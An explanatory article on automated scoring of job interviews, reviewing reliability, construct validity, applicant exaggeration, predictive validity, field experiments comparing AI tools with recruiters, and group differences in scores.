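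An employer should therefore trust the overall score more than the profile of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose Dana scores higher on team orientation than on composure. If the two scores spread equally widely, the reliability of the difference is

(average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

In Liff and colleagues' data, the retest correlations are 0.68 for team orientation and 0.70 for composure, which average 0.69, and the two scores correlate 0.59. The difference between a candidate's two scores therefore has a reliability of (0.69 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or about 0.24. The formula assumes independent errors, so the true figure is somewhat higher if a good day raises both scores. Even so, the difference is a poor basis for telling a recruiter that a candidate is better with colleagues than under pressure.

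Comparing 0.58 with 0.66 is a severe test of HireVue's software. Both scores behind the 0.58 come from the same kind of software and the same interview, which raises the correlation, while disagreement among raters lowers the 0.66. It would help to know how well the software's score for one competency, such as team orientation, matches human ratings of another, such as composure. Such correlations averaged about 0.20 in the mock interviews of Hickman and colleagues. HireVue's raters judged each answer on only one competency plus communication, so this comparison isn't possible for most pairs of competencies.

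Liff and colleagues call their evidence mixed, interpreting it as showing that the models measure distinct things but with "a high common method effect". For 13 of the 15 competencies, the score correlated significantly more strongly with human ratings of the same competency than with scores for the others. The difference was not significant for negotiation and persuasion, which were scored as one competency. The communication score correlated more strongly with the other scores (0.74) than with human ratings of communication (0.66).

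The overlap between scores has several proposed explanations. Some of it reflects real links between the qualities being scored, since a conscientious person is likely to do well on dependability, drive for results and safety. Clear speakers also give raters more evidence about their other qualities. Finally, several models use the same words, which makes their scores move together.

The design of the language features probably contributes too. Before building the fifteen models, HireVue fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict ratings of communication, so every competency score draws on features tuned to communication. Liff and colleagues suggest that future research try tuning on a single competency instead.

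Human interviewers are no better than the software at telling qualities apart, and are often worse, so a recruiter's five separate grades deserve the same suspicion. In a 2005 study by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, which Hickman and colleagues use as a benchmark, interview ratings of the same trait correlated 0.32 across methods, while ratings of different traits within one method correlated about 0.43.

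The 0.24 correlation with performance also does not show what the scores measure. A score labelled "composure" could predict good work in a call centre because it reflects fluency, which is useful there. The employer might be content with that, but if the same score were used for a warehouse job, less fluent applicants would lose points for lacking a quality the work hardly needs.

### Two reporters' tests

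Averages over thousands of interviews can hide strange results in individual ones. In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, the Bavarian public broadcaster, tested software from Retorio, a Munich company, for such results. *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, a critique of AI hiring tools, includes Retorio among the vendors that map the Big Five personality traits onto a candidate's body or recorded answers. The journalists had an actress deliver the same text with changes to her appearance and surroundings. Her personality scores changed when she wore glasses and when a bookshelf appeared in the background.

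Putting on glasses doesn't make anyone more or less conscientious. A bookshelf might be weak evidence about its owner, but an applicant can borrow one or use a picture of one. The score changed with these details even though the quality it was meant to measure stayed the same, which is a clear failure of construct validity.

One such comparison is enough to refute a claim that the score depends only on how the candidate behaves, but it can't show how large the effect usually is or whether glasses shift most people's scores in the same direction. Measuring that would require recording many people both with and without glasses, and repeating some recordings with nothing changed, because two takes are never quite identical. Editing a bookshelf into an existing recording is a better-controlled test because the performance stays exactly the same.

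Irrelevant factors also influence human judges. *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* reports experiments in which people rated candidates as more hirable when the picture and sound were better, even when warned not to let quality affect their ratings. A cheap webcam may therefore lower an applicant's score whether a person or software assigns it.

In 2021, the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested two automated interview systems for *MIT Technology Review*. Instead of answering in English, she read aloud from the German Wikipedia article on psychometrics. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English competence. The other system, myInterview, transcribed her German as a meaningless string of English words and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with myInterview said the software had inferred her personality from her intonation.

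Schellmann's single test shows almost conclusively that Curious Thing's English score had no working check that the applicant was speaking English. It provides little evidence of how well the system ranked people who did answer in English, and those rankings may have been sensible. To find out, its developers would need to compare its scores with those from an established English test, taken by applicants across the whole range of ability.

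Both tests are five years old, and the products have probably changed. A current language model would immediately recognise a German transcript as German. This would be harder if the speech recognition software had already transcribed the German as English words, as happened at myInterview.

### Exaggeration

Applicants also try to influence their scores, which psychologists call impression management. It can be honest, as when Dana picks her best example and tells it well, or deceptive, as when she claims to have reorganised the whole café. Some people exaggerate much more than others, so a score that rises with exaggeration partly measures willingness to exaggerate. The ranking would hardly change if everyone exaggerated equally.

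Personality questionnaires are easy to fake because people can choose the answers that make them look good. Hickman and colleagues saw interviews scored from behaviour as a possible remedy. They cite evidence that ordinary interviews are harder to fake than questionnaires, but say nobody knows whether this is true of automated interviews. Their participants were not competing for a job, although many students re-recorded their answers to make a better impression, some three times or more.

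*From Opacity to Transparency*, a 2026 study by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, examined how job seekers behave when they know that AI will evaluate their recorded answers. According to the university's account of the research, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), these participants admitted to considerably more exaggeration than those expecting a human evaluator, and an analysis of their videos and answers confirmed it. When asked whether exaggerating was ethical, participants said it was necessary in such an unpredictable situation.

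The AI system in the study, which is widely used in the industry, scored people who exaggerated as highly as people who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores and gave their best ratings to candidates who seemed more authentic. This difference may not hold everywhere, because earlier research has generally found interviewers poor at detecting deception. But a system that reads only a transcript cannot check whether Dana spoke to her colleague, and if the rubric gives credit for checking back two weeks later, she would get the same credit for making that up.

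Explaining the process helped people behave authentically. The researchers told one group that the system would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. Melancon reports that this group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator. Employers often fear that such information will help applicants game the system, and it could still do so where a real job is at stake or coaching firms learn the keywords.

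The effect of AI evaluation on applicants' honesty is not settled. In an earlier online experiment with 124 people, mostly German students, those who expected automatic evaluation deceived less and gave shorter answers than those who expected a human rater. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024) found that different AI interfaces could raise or lower both honest and deceptive impression management. Applicants' honesty may therefore depend as much on what they see on the screen and what they think the software scores highly as on whether AI evaluates them.

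Recording also gives applicants more chance to prepare. HR professionals interviewed for *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews*, a study in Türkiye, complained of rehearsed answers, leaked questions and candidates using generative AI during the assessment. One said candidates who communicated very well on video did not show the same energy face to face. Some of those candidates may have been calmer at home, in which case the recording measured their abilities better.

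*Better job application systems* (2025) proposes scoring applicants on cues that are hard to fake and using validated training labels. It demonstrates the idea with a prototype that assesses general mental ability. However, Hickman, Tay and Woo found that only words helped to predict cognitive ability, and words are what an applicant can most easily script. The proposal fits poorly with that finding if its cues lie in the voice or face.

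An employer can check the stories of the highest-scoring applicants by asking for details in a live interview or calling a former manager. This would catch some of the people who exaggerated to get past the cutoff, but it would not help honest applicants who scored just below the cutoff unless the employer went back to the recordings it had set aside.

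## Whether the score predicts later success

Employers mainly want a score to pick out people who will do the job well. Predictive validity is the correlation between a score and a later outcome, such as a supervisor's rating after six months. HireVue's scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance. Whether that is good depends on how the employer uses the scores and what it would use instead.

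### What a correlation of 0.24 buys

The earlier figure for this correlation, that about 58 of every 100 people in the top half on the score are also in the top half on performance, comes from treating an applicant's performance, Y, as partly the score and partly everything else:

Y = rX + √(1 − r²) Z

X is the score and Z stands for all the influences on performance that have nothing to do with the score, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose X and Z follow bell curves, and each applicant is a point on a graph with X on one axis and Z on the other. The points then thin out equally in every direction from the centre, so the share of applicants in any wedge with its tip at the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. High scorers fill one half of the graph. High performers fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge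 of π − arccos(r), which equals π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing by π, the angle that the high scorers take up, gives the chance that a high scorer is also a high performer:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.24, the formula gives 0.577. This is also the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly picked applicants would do the job better.

The score is more useful to a selective employer than the 58% figure suggests. If the employer takes the top 20 of 141 applicants, their scores will average about 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, and their performance will average r times that, or 0.38 standard deviations above the mean. The 20 will include about five of the 20 best performers, compared with about three if they were chosen at random, which is a real gain for an employer that makes hundreds of hires a year.

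The other fifteen of the best performers are rejected. The score is of very little use for predicting how any one applicant will perform, because the standard deviation of performance among applicants with identical scores is still √(1 − 0.24²), or 97%, of that among applicants in general.

### Corrected and uncorrected correlations

The natural comparison is a structured interview, in which a human interviewer asks everyone the same questions and rates the answers on a fixed scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and found that structured interviews predicted job performance best, with an average correlation of 0.42. This figure can't be compared directly with HireVue's 0.24, because only the 0.42 includes statistical corrections.

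One correction accounts for random error in the performance measure, usually supervisors' ratings. Researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If that reliability is 0.6, a common assumption, a correlation of 0.24 becomes 0.31.

The other correction is for range restriction. An employer has performance data only for the people it hired, and if it hired them on their scores, those scores all lie near the top. The narrower spread lowers the correlation. Where U is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among the people hired, the corrected value is

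rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

If an employer hires the top half of applicants by the score itself, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 0.60 of that among all applicants. U is then 1.67, and the correction raises an observed correlation of 0.24 to 0.38. But many studies test current employees who were hired by some other method. The spread of their scores is reduced only to the extent that the old method correlates with the new one. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if this correlation is 0.5 or less, and the employer hired more than one applicant in ten, at least 0.90 of the standard deviation remains. The correction then raises an observed 0.24 only to about 0.26.

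Earlier reviews took U from the studies with data on applicants and also applied it to studies of current employees. Sackett and colleagues, who admit they made and taught the same mistake, found that fixing it lowered most validity estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. Some other psychologists object that Sackett and colleagues now correct too little.

Corrected only for unreliable ratings, HireVue's scores reach perhaps 0.31, compared with 0.42 for human structured interviews. In the top-half calculation, these figures correspond to 60 and 64 people in 100. The modest advantage for human interviewers is uncertain because the two figures come from different jobs, applicants and measures of performance. The 0.42 also comes from interviews that researchers studied, and a tired recruiter skimming dozens of videos may do worse.

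### The Monash experiment

Having software and recruiters score the same interviews is more informative, and Avery and colleagues did this in a field experiment. In spring 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They told the applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned each a next step. The 667 people in the control group only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested. Another 94 were invited to a live interview on Zoom. The remaining 2,535 were invited to an asynchronous interview, recorded as either audio or video, and were told that either AI or the hiring team would evaluate it. The live interviewer read out the same five questions that the platform used and could not depart from them.

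In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% in the live interview group and 40% in the asynchronous group. The control group only had to click a link, which takes no effort, so the live interview is a fairer comparison for the asynchronous one. It kept 28 percentage points more of its applicants than the asynchronous interview, although with only 94 people in that group the true gap could easily be ten points larger or smaller.

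Automated scoring seems to explain little of this loss of applicants, most of which came with the recorded format regardless of who would judge the answers. Applicants who expected AI to evaluate them were 3 percentage points less likely to finish than those who expected people to, a difference that could be due to chance. Video deterred 6 percentage points more applicants than audio did.

Half the applicants dropped out when the interview was asynchronous, and strong applicants left at about the same rate as the rest. Among those with résumé scores in the top tenth, 92% continued in the control group and 44% in the asynchronous one. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview, while the control group had no such gap. The evidence that the format caused this gap is borderline (p = 0.055).

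To find out why people dropped out, the researchers showed 606 people in similar occupations a hypothetical invitation to either an asynchronous or a live interview. Those who saw the asynchronous invitation guessed that the employer had invited more applicants (35%, compared with 21% for the live interview) and rated the process as less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People who thought that more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to take part. When the researchers said that only 3% of applicants had received the asynchronous invitation, people rated their likelihood of taking part at 8.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.5 when the figure was 75%. An employer that invites fewer people, and tells them so, might therefore keep a larger share of them.

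#### Two shortlists from the same interviews

Four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the 1,019 completed interviews. The tool reads only transcripts and uses the same kind of model as HireVue. The recruiters applied the same rubric but watched or listened to the recordings. The recruiters' scores correlated 0.43 with the tool's and, for a sample of 100 candidates, 0.66 with one another.

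The two sets of scores produced quite different shortlists. Of the candidates in the software's top quarter, 48% were men and 37% came from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic. In the recruiters' top quarter, the figures were 63% and 30%. Men made up 59% of everyone interviewed and minorities 32%, so the software's list had a larger share of women and minorities than the interview pool, and the recruiters' list had a slightly smaller share.

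Avery and colleagues report a wider gap for the top tenth, where men made up 42% of the software's list and 63% of the recruiters'. But the recruiters gave so many candidates the same score that their cutoffs for the top tenth and the top quarter are the same, so their "top tenth" contains about a quarter of the candidates. Comparing the top-quarter lists is therefore more reliable.

#### Careers a year later

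A shortlist's make-up doesn't show whose judgment was better, so the researchers looked up the candidates on LinkedIn about a year after they applied and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome changes, in percentage points, when the score is one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome after about a year | Software's score | Recruiters' score | Evidence that the two differ |
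|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | Weak (10% level) |
| Employed, if unemployed before | +7.9 | +1.2 | Weak (10% level) |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | Strong (1% level) |

About 44% of candidates had a new job or role, but the chance was roughly 51% for a candidate whose software score was one standard deviation above average. When the researchers put the software's and recruiters' scores into one model, the software's score remained nearly as predictive as before, while the recruiters' score lost most of its predictive power. Although the recruiters could see or hear the candidates, their scores apparently added little information about who would get a new job.

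Avery and colleagues describe the software's scores as generally at least twice as predictive as either the recruiters' scores or an automated résumé score. Their own estimates for new jobs are a little lower, with the software's effect 1.8 times the recruiters' and about 1.3 times that of the résumé score among the people who did the interview. The strongest result is for seniority, an outcome they had not registered in advance, and it weakens when they adjust for experience, education and type of job. This is to be expected if the software's scores partly reflect experience, which an employer could read off a résumé.

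All these effects are small. The software's score accounts for 2.0% of the variation in who found a new job and the recruiters' score for 0.6%, equivalent to correlations of 0.14 and 0.08. A yes-or-no outcome lowers correlations, so 0.14 isn't directly comparable with HireVue's 0.24, but that doesn't make the score stronger evidence about an individual.

Experienced recruiters predicted less accurately than the software, possibly because their first impressions influenced their later scores. Their scores for later questions correlated above 0.80 with their score for the first, compared with around 0.5 for the software. Avery and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. Adding the later questions hardly improved the recruiters' predictions but steadily improved the software's. Nearly half of the recruiters' scores also fell between 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, and their scores became less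 predictive as the day went on. The candidates came to them in random order, so a run of unusual applicants in the evening is unlikely to explain the decline.

With only four recruiters, these patterns may reflect those four people as much as human judgment in general. Most candidates also had just one recruiter's score, and averaging several would reduce the noise. Given the recruiters' agreement of 0.66, the formula for the reliability of averaged scores predicts that a panel of four would raise their correlation with new jobs from 0.08 to about 0.09. Inconsistency between recruiters therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

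#### Career status as a measure of quality

The experiment is the best direct comparison so far of commercial scoring software with professional recruiters. It gives employers some reason to doubt that recruiters are the safer choice, but it is weaker evidence that the software finds better workers.

Getting a new job within a year doesn't show that a candidate does good work. Nearly a third of the candidates already had full-time jobs. One who stayed because of a pay rise would count as a failure, and one who left for a worse job would count as a success. Getting hired elsewhere also depends heavily on interviewing well, so a score that measured only interview skill would still predict it.

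Some of those employers may have used the same software. The platform's customers included over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Suppose the software gives Dana high scores at several companies because of how she tells a story, which has nothing to do with the work. One of them hires her, and her new job then appears to confirm the first score. Nobody knows how often this happened. The researchers could look for it by checking whether the software's advantage disappears among candidates who joined companies that don't use it.

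The scores also cover only people who completed an asynchronous interview. Six in ten of those invited never did, and the software may be better or worse at ranking them than at ranking the rest. A more convincing test would score every applicant, hide the scores from whoever does the hiring, and compare the scores with performance in the same job a year later. Few employers would want to run this test, because they would be paying for scores they couldn't use for a year.

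### AI interviewers with human judges

The largest experiment on AI interviews did not use automated scoring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, working with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits for other firms. They randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, a voice AI that identified itself as an AI at the start, or a choice between the two. Both interviewers followed the same guide and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardised test of language and analytical skills. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

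Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those whom people interviewed (9.73% compared with 8.70%). Applicants assigned to the AI interviewer were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to last at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviewer would do worse.

Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the productivity of the people hired did not decline. These findings are evidence against the explanation that offers increased because recruiters became more lenient, since the extra hires should then have been weaker and quicker to leave. Employment outcomes are better evidence than a LinkedIn profile, but a month is a short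 time and people can stay in a job without doing it well.

A plausible explanation, based on the transcripts, is that AI interviews covered more topics on average and contained more of the kinds of exchange that predicted an offer in human interviews. The difference in thoroughness was small, with 42% of AI interviews meeting the researchers' standard for a comprehensive interview, compared with 39% of human ones. In the 2026 version, the researchers put more weight on consistency. When recruiters each run interviews in their own way, some of the apparent variation between applicants comes from differences between recruiters, and using a single AI interviewer removes much of it.

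Another difference between the groups complicates this explanation. Recruiters had always conducted the human interviews they reviewed, but had taken no part in the AI interviews. They gave AI interviews higher scores, mostly by rating more people medium and fewer low, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when making offers. Some of the benefit might therefore come from having someone other than the interviewer judge the interview, which would also be possible with two human recruiters.

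Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. The share of applicants reporting gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with the AI. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical problems. Jabarian disclosed in the paper that he accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG Global Solutions after the study.

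The experiment gives employers a good reason to let software ask the questions in high-volume, entry-level hiring. Vendors cannot cite it as evidence for automated interview scores, because software did not score any of the interviews.

### AI interviews with AI ratings

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Better Together*, comes closer to testing the scores. It studies a system from the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the four researchers work. The system holds a conversational interview of 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs, and rates each skill as Not Familiar, Junior, Mid-level or Senior. Human recruiters use the ratings to draw up a shortlist. A hiring manager who doesn't know the ratings then interviews the finalists and passes or fails them.

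In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four software and data jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned applicants either to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score, or to recruiters who also saw the AI's report. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed the hiring manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Because everyone had done the AI interview, willingness to do one can't explain the 17.5-point difference. However, the estimate is based on only 140 finalists, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 1 to 34 points.

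The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. Only a quarter of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it. Finalists from the invited group had a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than finalists from the group screened by résumé as usual, but with 35 finalists in each group, chance could explain the difference. The difference also combines two effects, because recruiters had better information and were mostly choosing among applicants keen enough to complete a 40-minute AI interview.

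The report seems to help partly by exposing inflated résumés. About 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer read 60 of the transcripts and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate showed any proficiency in a skill. This check did not test the distinction between Junior and Mid-level, which mattered more for the shortlists.

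Past data from the platform suggest that the ratings are most useful for people with short work histories. Aka and colleagues trained models to predict who would pass the hiring manager's interview and measured how often a model ranked a random person who passed above a random person who failed. Adding the AI's ratings to conventional information raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs. All of these people had already got past a recruiter, so the figures may not hold for applicants in general.

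In both experiments and in the past data, the outcome measured is the result of another interview. Singhania and colleagues had also tested their video scores against interview outcomes, at three companies. Agreement with a knowledgeable hiring manager is useful, especially for technical skills that a manager can probe directly. But if AI interviews and managers both favour people who explain themselves fluently, the ratings will look accurate even where fluency matters little to the work. Aka and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on performance or retention after hiring.

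The researchers checked LinkedIn after five months for some of the applicants in the second experiment, mainly those with the highest résumé scores. Of those who passed the AI interview by the platform's standard, 23% reported a new job, compared with 21% of those who completed it but failed and 16% of those who never completed it. Finishing the interview was thus more closely related to finding a job than passing it was, probably because people who finish are searching harder. Harder searching may also explain some of the new jobs in the Monash experiment, if candidates who put more effort into their recorded answers also put more into looking for work.

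## Differences in scores between groups

A score can predict performance fairly well for applicants in general and still put one group at a disadvantage. Disputes about this are often confused because people use "bias" to mean at least four different things.

The simplest measure of a difference between groups is the gap between their average scores. Researchers usually divide this gap by the standard deviation of scores within the groups to get a standardised difference, d. The largest d in HireVue's validation study was 0.14.

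Differences in selection rates affect applicants more directly than differences in scores. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, so if 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the ratio for women is 0.8. According to the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for the effect of a hiring method that disproportionately screens out one group. Smaller differences can also count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

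This four-fifths rule may not last, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, plans to rescind the guidelines that contain it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) projects a final decision in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Applicants could still sue over adverse impact, because that right comes from a statute.

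Measurement bias occurs when people who are equal in the quality being measured get different scores because of their group. Detecting it requires a second, trustworthy measure of that quality.

Predictive bias means that the same score goes with different later performance in different groups. Researchers test for it by fitting

performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

where group is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance for everyone. If only b₃ is zero and b₂ is positive, people in the second group outperform people in the first who had the same score. The test needs performance records for many hires from each group, which few employers have.

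Any of these can occur without the others. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, give the example of height. An accurate measure shows that men are taller on average, and this doesn't make it biased. A biased measure can also show no difference between groups. Suppose one group is half a standard deviation better at problem solving, and the software wrongly takes half a standard deviation off each member's score. Both groups then have the same average and pass at the same rate, but the software underrates everyone in the better group.

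Two groups with the same average score can have different selection rates. If one group's scores spread 0.8 times as widely as the other's, a cutoff that passes 10% of the group with the wider spread passes about 5.5% of the other group, an impact ratio of 0.55.

Random error alone can cause predictive bias. A high score is partly luck, so the best estimate of someone's true level lies between their score and their group's average:

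expected true level = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

If a score has a reliability of 0.7 and the true gap between two groups is half a standard deviation, people from different groups with the same score have expected true levels 0.15 standard deviations apart, even though the software treated them alike. A score with measurement bias can also pass the test for predictive bias. If the software and the supervisors both mark down people who speak tentatively, the score may predict the supervisors' ratings equally well for everyone.

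### How the cutoff changes the impact ratio

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages differ by 0.14 standard deviations. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average, the impact ratio is

[1 − Φ(z + 0.14)] / [1 − Φ(z)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

| Higher-scoring group passing | Lower-scoring group passing | Impact ratio |
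|---|---|---|
| 67% | 61% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 44% | 0.89 |
| 15% | 12% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 7.8% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.68% | 0.68 |

With the same tool, the lower-scoring group's pass rate can be well above four-fifths of the higher-scoring group's if half the higher-scoring group passes, but below four-fifths if only the top tenth does. On a bell curve, the number of people drops quickly far from the average, so a small downward shift in scores removes a large share of the few who would have passed.

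A good ratio at a lenient cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the ratio will be good at a strict one. Singhania and colleagues found ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 for gender and race when they rejected only the bottom third of candidates, which they say is how companies generally use these tools. At that cutoff, even a gap of a third of a standard deviation gives a ratio of about 0.81, but the same gap gives 0.53 when only a tenth of the higher-scoring group passes.

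### Words, voices and faces

Some parts of a recording widen the score gap between groups more than others. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, collected mock interviews for a team-leader role from 733 people, mostly students, and had trained raters judge how hireable each person was. They then drew a sample of 262 men and 262 women with almost the same average rating. Choosing the top tenth by the human ratings selected men and women at the same rate (an impact ratio of 1.0), so any lower ratio from a model's scores would come from the model.

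The researchers trained models on the interviewees' words, their voices, their faces and movements, or all three. They also trained versions without the features that revealed gender. The table shows averages over 100 rounds of training.

| Model's input | Correlation with human ratings | Impact ratio, top tenth | Correlation without gendered features | Impact ratio without gendered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
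| Words | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.87 |

Scoring voices and faces as well as words raised the correlation by only 0.01, lowered the impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.76, and increased the difference in accuracy between women and men from 0.04 to 0.09. Faces and movements on their own barely predicted the ratings and produced by far the most unequal selection, which supports HireVue's decision to stop scoring them.

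The exact ratios are less certain. The top tenth is only about 52 people, and because the researchers always divide the smaller selection rate by the larger, chance alone pushes the ratio below 1. If the top tenth were picked at random from the same 524 people, the ratio would average about 0.82 and would fall below four-fifths nearly half the time. The 0.87 for words is no evidence of a gap, and the 0.76 for all three is only slightly below the random average. The 0.52 is much harder to attribute to chance. Repeating the training 100 times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because each round used the same people.

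The team's other study, the guide with the height example, applied several fairness tests to mock interviews with 511 students. The human raters' top tenth again included equal shares of the women and the men. The model's top tenth included 11% of the women and 8% of the men, a ratio of 0.70, although its scores were about equally accurate for both (correlations of 0.43 and 0.44). That top tenth must have contained about 36 women and 15 men, so giving two of the women's places to men would have raised the ratio to 0.84.

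The difference in averages is firmer evidence because it uses all the students. The raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on hireability, and the model scored them 0.37 higher. The gap between men and women also widened for the other six qualities, including extraversion, where it went from 0.09 to 0.49. Booth and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of the model's predictions contributed to this. An imperfect model's predictions cluster around the average, so the same gap in points is larger when measured in standard deviations. If the predictions spread 0.43 times as widely as the ratings, matching the correlation between the two, a gap of 0.11 would become 0.26, which would account for a little over half of the increase for hireability.

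### Bias in the human ratings

Both studies treat human ratings as correct. If the raters were unfair to a group, a model that copied their ratings perfectly would still pass the tests for measurement bias.

Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, looked for unfairness in ratings of 260 people's mock interviews for an office job. Two coders labelled each interviewee's apparent race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, among other things, and the room behind them. A model given only these labels, and nothing about the answers, predicted fairly well which answers the raters had scored above average. It was correct for 74% of the answers it placed in that category, compared with 51% for guessing.

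This result is weaker than it looks because each person answered eight questions, and the same people's answers appeared in both the training and the test data. A person's combination of labels may nearly identify them, so the model could have learned how well each individual did. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not hold for new interviewees.

*Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2026) covers 626 mock interviews and 523 interviews with real applicants to competitive education programmes. Standardising how human judges evaluated the interviews reduced bias related to sex but not to other characteristics. Video backgrounds that revealed a personal or protected status were very rare and had no relation to the ratings.

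Whether software or human recruiters seem fairer depends on which difference one cares about. In the Monash experiment, men made the software's top quarter at about 0.64 times the rate of women, while women made the recruiters' top quarter at about 0.85 times the rate of men. The software's list is better for women, but it falls below the four-fifths rule's minimum ratio of 0.8, and the recruiters' list does not. Neither ratio shows whether anyone got the wrong score.

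### Reducing the gap

Leaving an applicant's gender out of the model does little if other features reveal it. In the study of words, voices and faces, voice features identified gender almost perfectly. Booth and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict gender, deleted the ten features most useful for the prediction, and repeated this until the model's accuracy was close to chance. This removed about a third of the word features and nearly all the voice and face features.

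For the model that used everything, this raised the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.87 and lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.46 to 0.38. At the lower correlation, about 62 of every 100 people in the top half on the score would also be in the top half on the ratings, down from 65. Booth and colleagues favour this method because the resulting model can't distinguish men from women. But using only words from the start gave the same impact ratio with a correlation of 0.45, which looks like the better choice for most employers.

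Developers can also keep the features and penalise group differences while they set the weights, as HireVue does. One way to do this is to add a third term to the two that ridge regression minimises:

γ(average score of group A − average score of group B)²

where a larger γ puts more pressure on the gap. Suppose the word "asked" earns points and women use it more often than men. The penalty reduces its weight and shifts some of it to words that carry similar information and that both groups use equally. Accuracy hardly suffers if such words exist, but falls further if they don't. The developers need to know people's groups only during training, so the finished formula can score Dana without knowing her gender.

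Equalising the groups' average scores can itself create measurement bias if the groups really differ in the quality being measured. Developers who trust their raters could instead penalise score gaps between groups only among people with the same rating. This leaves any group difference in the ratings intact, so it is a poor choice if the raters were prejudiced.

Booth and colleagues also tried standardising men's and women's features separately. The impact ratio rose to 0.81 with no loss of accuracy, but they note that the US has banned this kind of adjustment in hiring since 1991.

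Singhania and colleagues suggest a simpler option, in which employers lower the cutoff for everyone and rely more on later interviews to select candidates. This brings the impact ratio closer to 1, but it takes more of recruiters' time, and the gap may reappear when they choose among the larger group.

### Disability

A disability can interfere with almost every step between a recording and a score. Booth and colleagues mention that a speech impediment can remove information before it reaches the listener. In an automated interview, a stammer might cause transcription errors, and someone who speaks slowly might run out of time before reaching the point of their story. Software that measures facial movements could give someone with facial paralysis a low score for positive emotion. If it measures gaze or head position, it could penalise an autistic applicant who avoids looking at the camera.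 Scoring only the transcript prevents these problems with facial movement, gaze and head position, but it doesn't prevent transcription errors or give slow speakers more time.

Human interviewers make similar mistakes, such as taking a stammer for nervousness or averted eyes for dishonesty. In a live interview, though, the applicant can explain and the interviewer can wait. Neither is possible in a recorded interview, even if a person watches it later.

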